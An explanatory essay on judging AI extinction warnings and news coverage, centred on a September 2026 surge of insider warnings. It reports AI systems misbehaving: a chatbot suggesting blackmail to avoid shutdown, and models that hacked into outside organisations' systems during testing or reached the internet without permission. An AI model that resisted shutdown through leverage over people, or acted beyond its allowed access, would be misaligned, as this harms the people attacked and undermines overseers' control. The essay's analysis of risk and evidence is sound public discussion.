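The number of people who see a warning can also depend on something as trivial as one word in a title. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

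### September 2026

The surge in coverage began with people inside the two best-known AI companies. The last column of the table distinguishes new evidence about how AI systems behave from new testimony (what insiders said they believed) and repetition of that testimony.

| 2026 | What happened | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July to early August | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose that their models got past other organisations' security | Evidence about AI systems |
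| Early September | Altman and other OpenAI leaders warn that AI is entering a frightening phase | Testimony |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and two senior colleagues back the warning | Testimony |
| 9 September | The post passes 100 million views, and Fox News interviews Coxon | Mostly repetition |
| 10 September | The post passes 150 million views, and a Pentagon official has rejected the warning | Repetition and a denial |
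| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down | Testimony |
| 14 September | A Fox News column describes a "tidal wave" of coverage | Repetition |

Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. Coxon wrote in the resignation post that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote replies from that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (keeping AI in line with human intentions), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic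 researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

The next day, a news broadcast on the public television station TPT quoted the post at length and reported that it had been seen more than 70 million times. Coxon told Fox News that there was "hard proof" that people didn't know how to control AI, and told MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. The Daily Wire (2026) lists Variety, TIME and NBC News among the outlets that ran similar stories.

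The Trump administration was calmer. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the claim as a "doom loop". *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (WFMD, 2026), the Fox News column in the table, reports that Trump said he had no concerns about AI when asked. Senators from both parties were more alarmed. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for colleagues.

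Views of Coxon's post are a better measure of the jump than anything available for newspapers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with two earlier resignations. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI with a very similar complaint about safety, which got 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic warning that "the world is in peril", and got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Forlini (2026) reports that Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, about 25 times as many as Leike's. The same person can view a post several times, so the number of people reached may be smaller, and the number of news stories need not have grown 25-fold.

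### What was new that month?

Most of the new evidence about AI systems had come out before coverage of extinction took off in September. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News notes that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but the AI systems still went beyond their tasks.

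In the week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. That is evidence about people misusing AI rather than about AI escaping control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had concluded that current systems were not capable of escaping control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The insiders were mostly making forecasts about future systems.

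Their forecasts were less new than they seemed to first-time readers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction from AI, that Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 percent, and that Amodei had given a 25 percent chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI.

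Some of the testimony did add information. Hubinger, who was responsible for the work meant to prevent the disaster, said publicly that there was no plan yet. If Marks's remark was accurate, junior staff were not the only ones worried. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that humanity would probably lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better safeguards. Amodei warned of a different danger on a much shorter timescale, saying that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

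Most of the rest of the coverage was repetition. Someone who had read the posts by Coxon, Hubinger and Marks on Tuesday night learned little more about the danger from an article in Variety on Thursday. VandeHei and Allen took the warnings seriously after months of talking to people inside the companies, but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". If journalists can't check a warning, readers can't count each article about it as a separate investigation.

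Repetition can also distort a warning. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worries that Coxon's "could" will get dropped, turning a possibility into a date. The timescales were also easy to confuse. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. A reader who merged the two would get a chance of more than 10 percent by 2030, which neither of them had given.

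### Why did this warning spread when others hadn't?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had already turned against AI for other reasons. Hinton resigned in 2023, when ChatGPT was a novelty and hardly anybody objected to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Opinion shifted in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. People angry about their power bills may have been more willing to believe damaging claims about the companies responsible.

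The earlier warnings don't fit this explanation very well. Sharma's resignation post came just as opinion was turning, yet it got fewer views in two days than Leike's got in total when few people cared about data centres. The July letter came when opposition was strong, and its signatories were far more senior than Coxon, but it didn't cause anything like the September surge. Public anger may have helped, but it wasn't enough to make a warning spread.

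Other differences could matter as much. The post described the danger in plain words, whereas the July letter asked for support for "pacing". A senior colleague who still worked at the company agreed with the post within hours and supplied a number. The summer's hacking incidents had also made it easier to imagine AI getting out of control.

Luck probably also played a part. Lichtenberg cites Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, and adds that such cascades often start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share a post first. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the reach of Coxon's post didn't make it more credible than Sharma's. Paid promotion probably wasn't a major direct cause. The two ControlAI videos together had 3.4 million views, about 2 percent as many as Coxon's post. Months of sponsored videos may still have made some viewers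 more receptive.

### Did the public become more worried?

Polls from before and after the surge seem to show fear rising steeply.

| Poll of Americans | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Politico | Mid-September 2026 | 63% saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac | Late September 2026 | 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

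The three figures come, in order, from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They don't show a rise of 20 points, because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent would tell YouGov that it was unlikely, and could still tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. The questions might have produced roughly the same three percentages even if they had all been asked on one day. The October 2025 figure also shows that most Americans already took extinction seriously before the surge, when the subject had supposedly dropped out of conversation.

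Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question in March and September, which allows a fair comparison. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That counts against a general shift in opinion, but people can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, although the month's most famous warning had been about AI killing everyone.

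According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023, when YouGov first asked, to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. We can't tell how much of the rise among liberals happened in September. But conservatives lived through the same surge in coverage, and Fox News covered the subject heavily, so coverage alone doesn't explain who became worried. Many conservatives may have followed the president, who wasn't worried.

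YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found a similar split, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considering the risks of AI "very serious". Worry therefore probably increased that month, but the polls don't show by how much.

### After the peak

Within two weeks journalists were reporting on the coverage itself. The public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to the "feverish debate". A column by Linehan (2026), *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the reporting gave readers too few answers. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of repeating the industry's doomsday talk for weeks. The argument was still going on in October, when *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer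 Philip Ball, urged people to challenge the story. A simple count of articles about AI and extinction would include many that told readers not to worry, as with the stolen climate emails in 2009.

The amount of coverage by early December 2026 is harder to estimate. No published count like the ones for 2022 to 2024 seems to include that autumn, and people's impressions are unreliable after such a peak. If the number of stories about AI and extinction had risen tenfold in September and then fallen by 80 percent, the subject would seem to have gone quiet, even though the press would still be publishing twice as many stories about it as in August.

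## How should a non-expert weigh quiet or loud coverage of AI risk?

Someone who read about human extinction every day in September 2026 and notices fewer such stories in December may wonder whether the danger rose and then fell. There are three sensible but conflicting views about what to conclude from the amount of coverage.

On one view, quiet coverage is fair evidence against a grave danger, because many capable people would gain from exposing one. A reporter who proved that an AI company was losing control of its product would have a major story, and rival companies, opposition politicians, lawyers and investors betting against the company would also benefit. Thousands of capable people study AI systems every day, whereas hardly anyone was looking for radon in Pennsylvania basements in 1983. If the people studying AI had found a grave danger, the public would probably have heard about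 it.

Others think quiet coverage is almost no evidence about a latent risk. The AI system they fear doesn't exist yet, so nobody can catch it misbehaving, no matter how hard they look or how much they would gain. Similarly, geologists don't find it reassuring that the Cascadia fault has produced no great earthquake since 1700.

Still others would ignore the amount of coverage and ask what experts think. A woman who finds a lump sees a doctor rather than counting newspaper articles about cancer. Whether a warning about AI gets covered also depends partly on luck, as it probably did with Coxon's post.

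### Who could detect the danger, and who would report it?

The argument about incentives works well for harm that outsiders can see. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, everyone would hear about it within hours. A reader who has heard of no such disaster can be nearly certain that there hasn't been one.

Early signs that a system is escaping control are much harder to see, because they appear mainly in the records of the company that built it. A few outsiders get access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a pilot project in which it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. But some models are never released. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report refers to two internal models.

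Companies can also overlook what their own models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases of its models breaking into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found only after it began gathering transcripts for METR in August. Apparently no insider knew about the January case for about seven months, so nobody could have leaked it.

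OpenAI's incident became public sooner, but it still took weeks. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and began hacking other companies in July, and that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. They add that an August investigation by METR showed the incident was worse than OpenAI had implied. They have long argued that AI will kill everyone, so they have a reason to choose alarming examples, but readers can check the dates.

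People inside the companies do voice their opinions publicly, as they did in September, so secrecy mostly hides the evidence behind those opinions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so this was much less severe than the secrecy at Kyshtym, where Soviet officials hid the accident itself. But readers and journalists still have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

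Full access wouldn't solve the problem either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model has a dangerous hidden tendency. There is a 40 percent chance that someone detects it, a 50 percent chance that they then make it public, and an 80 percent chance that the news then reaches our reader. Together, these give her a 16 percent chance of hearing about it. If she has a 5 percent chance of hearing a false alarm about a model without the tendency, hearing nothing should lower her probability that the tendency exists from 10 percent to about 9 percent. Ambitious reporters and rivals make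 little difference because they can't expose a problem that nobody has found.

### Low risk now and high risk later

Many arguments about AI risk go wrong because one person means the models that exist today and another means the models of 2030.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its attempts to train the models to behave well, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

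This review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The veto makes a reassuring review weaker evidence, since the public might never have seen a damning one. But Anthropic removed nothing, and a company that wanted to suppress criticism would be very unlikely to have allowed that last phrase.

The review is reassuring about AI, but if the models are safe because their abilities are limited, that reassurance won't last as they become more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Its evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

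People on both sides of the debate distinguish present from future risk. Ten months before backing Coxon, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues against doom on the grounds that AI agents are too unreliable to take over. But he says this protects us only for now, and that the gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably will close.

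The risk of an AI catastrophe in a single year can be much lower than the risk over several years. Suppose the chance is 0.1 percent in 2026 and triples every year. Most people would call the 2026 risk low, but the total risk by the end of 2030 is about 12 percent. Even under these gloomy assumptions, 2026 had a 99.9 percent chance of passing without a catastrophe, so a safe 2026 is almost no evidence against them.

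### Five copies of one warning

Loud coverage creates a different problem, because readers can mistake repetition for confirmation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger. She reads an insider's warning and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. Over the next few days she reads four more articles that repeat the warning and add no new evidence. If she wrongly treats the five articles as independent evidence, she multiplies her original odds by 2 five times, or by 32 in total. Her odds become 32:9, and her probability rises to 78 percent.

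The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second voice adds something. In Goldman (2001), *Experts*, the rule amounts to this:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

Both chances assume that the first person has already made the claim. If the second person is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, the part in brackets is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if he often disagrees. Similarly, a newspaper that reports 40 percent of dramatic resignations, regardless of whether the people resigning are right, adds no more evidence than one that reports them all.

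According to Goldman, a second person's agreement can add evidence if that person reached the conclusion by a separate route or checked the first person's reasons for flaws. Hubinger had his own grounds for a view, so his support for Coxon was stronger evidence than a news article. If he had a 75 percent chance of supporting such a post when the danger was grave and a 50 percent chance when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio was 1.5, and our reader should move from 18 to 25 percent. But he and Coxon had worked at the same company and probably knew much of the same evidence, so the reader shouldn't treat his support as fully independent.

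An independent expert also adds little evidence when he repeats an opinion he has already given. Ball reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". The presenter was stunned, but Hinton had been giving similar figures for years, so viewers who already knew his opinion learned almost nothing about the danger.

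Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent voices is not always true. Repetition can carry some information. If a newspaper's science editor rejects nine weak warnings for every one she prints, her decision to print a warning is slight evidence for it. It is doubtful that September's coverage involved that kind of selection. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeated round percentages and seldom asked for evidence, and Ball likewise found remarkably little questioning of where the claims came from.

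### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Critics say companies call their own product deadly because it helps them sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors will pay most for the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public. Serazio also suggests that the claim helps sell AI for everyday work, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation should be able to handle email.

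Other critics think the warnings are meant to distract people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that executives raised the alarm just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that executives including Elon Musk signed the letter asking for a pause in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them paused. He argues that talk of future catastrophe made present harms such as discrimination look small, and made the companies look like the only people able to control what they had built.

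Defenders point to people who gave something up to speak. Hinton left Google. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon quit the industry altogether. Bode replies that Coxon had already made a small fortune, which would make the sacrifice smaller than it looks.

Warnings from outside the companies are harder for critics to explain as a sales pitch. Turing made his prediction in 1951, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and neither was selling an AI product. A sales motive may explain why executives repeat the idea, but it can't explain where the idea came from.

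Dario Amodei has also defended Anthropic, in reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, by listing safety measures that cost it money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and a dropped commitment to stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risk was under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Amodei's safety measures had substantial costs, but thinks other considerations sometimes forced the company to take them.

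A warning's strength as evidence depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no grave danger. The table uses invented numbers and starts from a probability of 10 percent.

| Why an executive might warn | Chance of a warning if the danger is grave | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To distract from other harms | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
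| To sell the product | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| From conviction, although it hurts the business | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

A company that warns about AI to distract from its other troubles times the warning to suit those troubles, so the warning isn't evidence either way. A warning meant as a sales pitch is slight evidence of danger, because dangerous AI would also be powerful and so easier to boast about. Even the worst motive only lowers a warning's likelihood ratio to about 1, which doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Serazio himself says the risks can be real even if the warnings are advertising.

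The third row assumes that the speaker would know. An employee who resigns on principle shows that she believes what she says, but sincere people are often wrong. A reader who is sure she is sincere but doubts her judgment should use a ratio much lower than 8.

Most readers can't tell what an executive's motive is. If our reader thinks selling and conviction are equally likely motives, she can average the chances in those two rows. She gets 50 percent and 27.5 percent, a ratio of about 1.8, so her estimate rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

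Other evidence about motive is mixed. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the warnings. This counts against the sales-pitch theory, though share prices fall for many reasons and a sales pitch can fail. Kayser-Bril's history can also be read two ways. He contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which disputed the evidence against their product, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down its risks. He takes the contrast as a sign of a cunning new strategy. But if companies normally hide their dangers, an AI company whose head of alignment research admits it has no plan for controlling superintelligence is saying something salespeople usually avoid.

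Some people ask why anyone who believed the warnings would keep building AI. According to Stanciuc, Coxon answered that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. That may be a bad reason, but it makes their staying only weak evidence that they don't believe their own warnings.

### Can a non-expert choose between experts?

Experts disagree about AI, so asking one is less useful than it would be if they agreed. The non-expert has to decide whom to believe without being able to judge the technical arguments. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help, and the table applies them to AI.

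| Evidence | How it applies to AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One side may leave the other's objections unanswered | Practised debaters sound better informed than they are |
| Agreement from other experts | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed the 2023 extinction statement | Sutskever was Hinton's student, and all three know each other's work |
| Credentials | Hinton has a Nobel prize | He didn't win it for forecasting |
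| Interests | Employees may own shares in their company | Safety researchers also need funding |
| Track record | Experts have made many earlier forecasts about AI | Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction |

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that those three signatories are the most cited living scientists in the field. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but experts' numerical estimates deserve less trust. The paper quotes Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. When one expert's figures differ this much, a reader should take them to mean that the risk is high enough to worry about and ignore the exact percentages.

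Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence available to novices. Ordinary people can't predict an eclipse, but they can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. They can't check a forecast of extinction this way, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. But they can check the same person's forecasts about what AI would be able to do by a certain year. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. If so, we should have less confidence in their timetables. The same test applies to sceptics, and anyone who said in 2025 that AI agents couldn't hack into real companies was wrong too.

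Evidence about a source's interests is often easier for a layperson to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies funded by non-profits but only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. If AI companies behave similarly, a company's statement that its model is safe should reassure readers much less than the same statement from an outsider. Biases that a whole field shares are harder to allow for. Goldman warns that researchers may exaggerate their evidence to win funding, and a layperson can't easily tell whether people who study AI safety do this.

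Counting the experts on each side doesn't settle disagreements either. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs shouldn't side with the creationists. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and casts doubt on whether such methods reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgment.

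A reader of AI news who has no idea which of two experts to trust can average their estimates. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, she gets about 5 percent. Averaging is crude, but it is more reasonable than adopting whichever number she heard last.

Expert judgment is a better guide to AI risk than the amount of news coverage, but it isn't good enough to settle the question. A non-expert can still use the amount of coverage as a sign that something may have happened and that it might be worth looking into.

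### A short procedure

A reader who wants to look can do four things:

1. Trace the stories back to their sources, and count the sources instead of the stories.
2. Ask how much coverage you would expect if the danger were grave, and how much if it were slight.
3. Apply Mazur's two markers of a true warning. Did it come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and was the news free of similar scares at the time?
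4. Read the document behind the story, or at least its summary.

June 2026 is a good test of this procedure because the press wrote little about extinction that month. A reader who looked for sources would have found no major new warning, but the old ones still counted as evidence. The scientists who signed the 2023 extinction statement hadn't withdrawn their names when newspapers stopped mentioning it.

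She would next ask how likely a quiet month was. Suppose she thought it was 95 percent likely if the danger was slight and 90 percent likely if it was grave but lay mostly in future systems. The quiet should then have lowered her probability of grave danger from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. Mazur's markers apply only to warnings, so they could not help her interpret the quiet. She could, however, read METR (2026), a review published in May of part of Anthropic's February risk report.

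She would have ended the month with almost the same belief she started with, and that was the right result. If Yudkowsky and colleagues have their dates right, OpenAI's agents were already on the internet without permission that June, and nobody had told the public. Someone who took the quiet coverage as good evidence that AI systems were under control would have been wrong.

There was far more coverage to trace in September 2026, but most of the stories came from either a few insiders' warnings or the companies' and METR's published accounts of the summer's hacking incidents.

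The incidents were better evidence of AI risk than the reach of Coxon's post, because models are more likely to break into other organisations' systems if AI is hard to control.

Mazur's markers count against Coxon's warning, which was a personal statement rather than research and came when people were already angry about data centres. The incident reports do better by these markers, although companies and METR aren't quite the scientific institutions Mazur had in mind. The markers are only rough guides, as Rachel Carson's warning showed.

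Many readers of the headlines would have missed details in the underlying documents. Anthropic says that in all four of its incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. These details make the incidents less sinister than "AI hacks three companies" suggests, but not harmless, because the models broke into real systems and the company took months to notice one of the cases.

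Suppose the reader assigns a ratio of 1.5 to the incidents, 1.5 to the insiders' warnings taken together, and 1 to everything else. Her estimate rises from 10 percent to 20. If she already took the incidents into account when they came out in the summer, she should count only the warnings, which brings her to about 14 percent. These ratios are invented, and reasonable people could choose others. A ratio of 1.2 for both the incidents and the warnings would bring her to 14 percent, and a ratio of 3 for both would bring her to 50. She has to choose the ratios herself, but following the procedure keeps her from multiplying by them again for every article she reads.

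### Does this ask too much of laypeople?

Most people have jobs and children and won't spend their evenings reading about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, is 186 pages long.

The procedure takes less work than it seems to. That report's executive summary is about four pages long, and the section on the limitations of its argument about misalignment is about two. A reader can learn from that section's headings alone, for example, that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may detect tests more often, than the company believes. METR's review of the section on automated research states its main conclusion in its first sentence.

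A reader doesn't need to trace every story to its source. Doing so often takes only a minute, because most articles name the person or document they are based on. She can also rely on a friend or journalist who reads the documents, as long as she doesn't count that person and the documents as separate evidence.

Someone who won't do even that much can follow a simpler rule and not change her mind about AI just because the number of stories has changed. This takes no time and would have protected her from most of the mistakes described here. She would miss some real evidence, but waiting a month for a good summary would mislead her less than treating each headline as a new discovery.

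The procedure may well leave a non-expert with a small probability, perhaps 1 percent or 5 percent. Rounding it down to zero would be a mistake, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths. People insure their houses against fires with less than a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and they don't regret the insurance when there is no fire.

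A small probability doesn't justify every precaution, because precautions have drawbacks and may not work. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent could reasonably oppose stopping all AI development, because that would mean giving up whatever good AI might do, including new medicines. Measures with smaller drawbacks are easier to defend. Cotra wants companies and outside evaluators to publish much more of their evidence about whether people could lose control of AI. Companies would have to give up some secrets, which might help their competitors. But the evidence would be useful even if the danger turned out to be slight, because people would then have a better reason not to worry than a lack of headlines.
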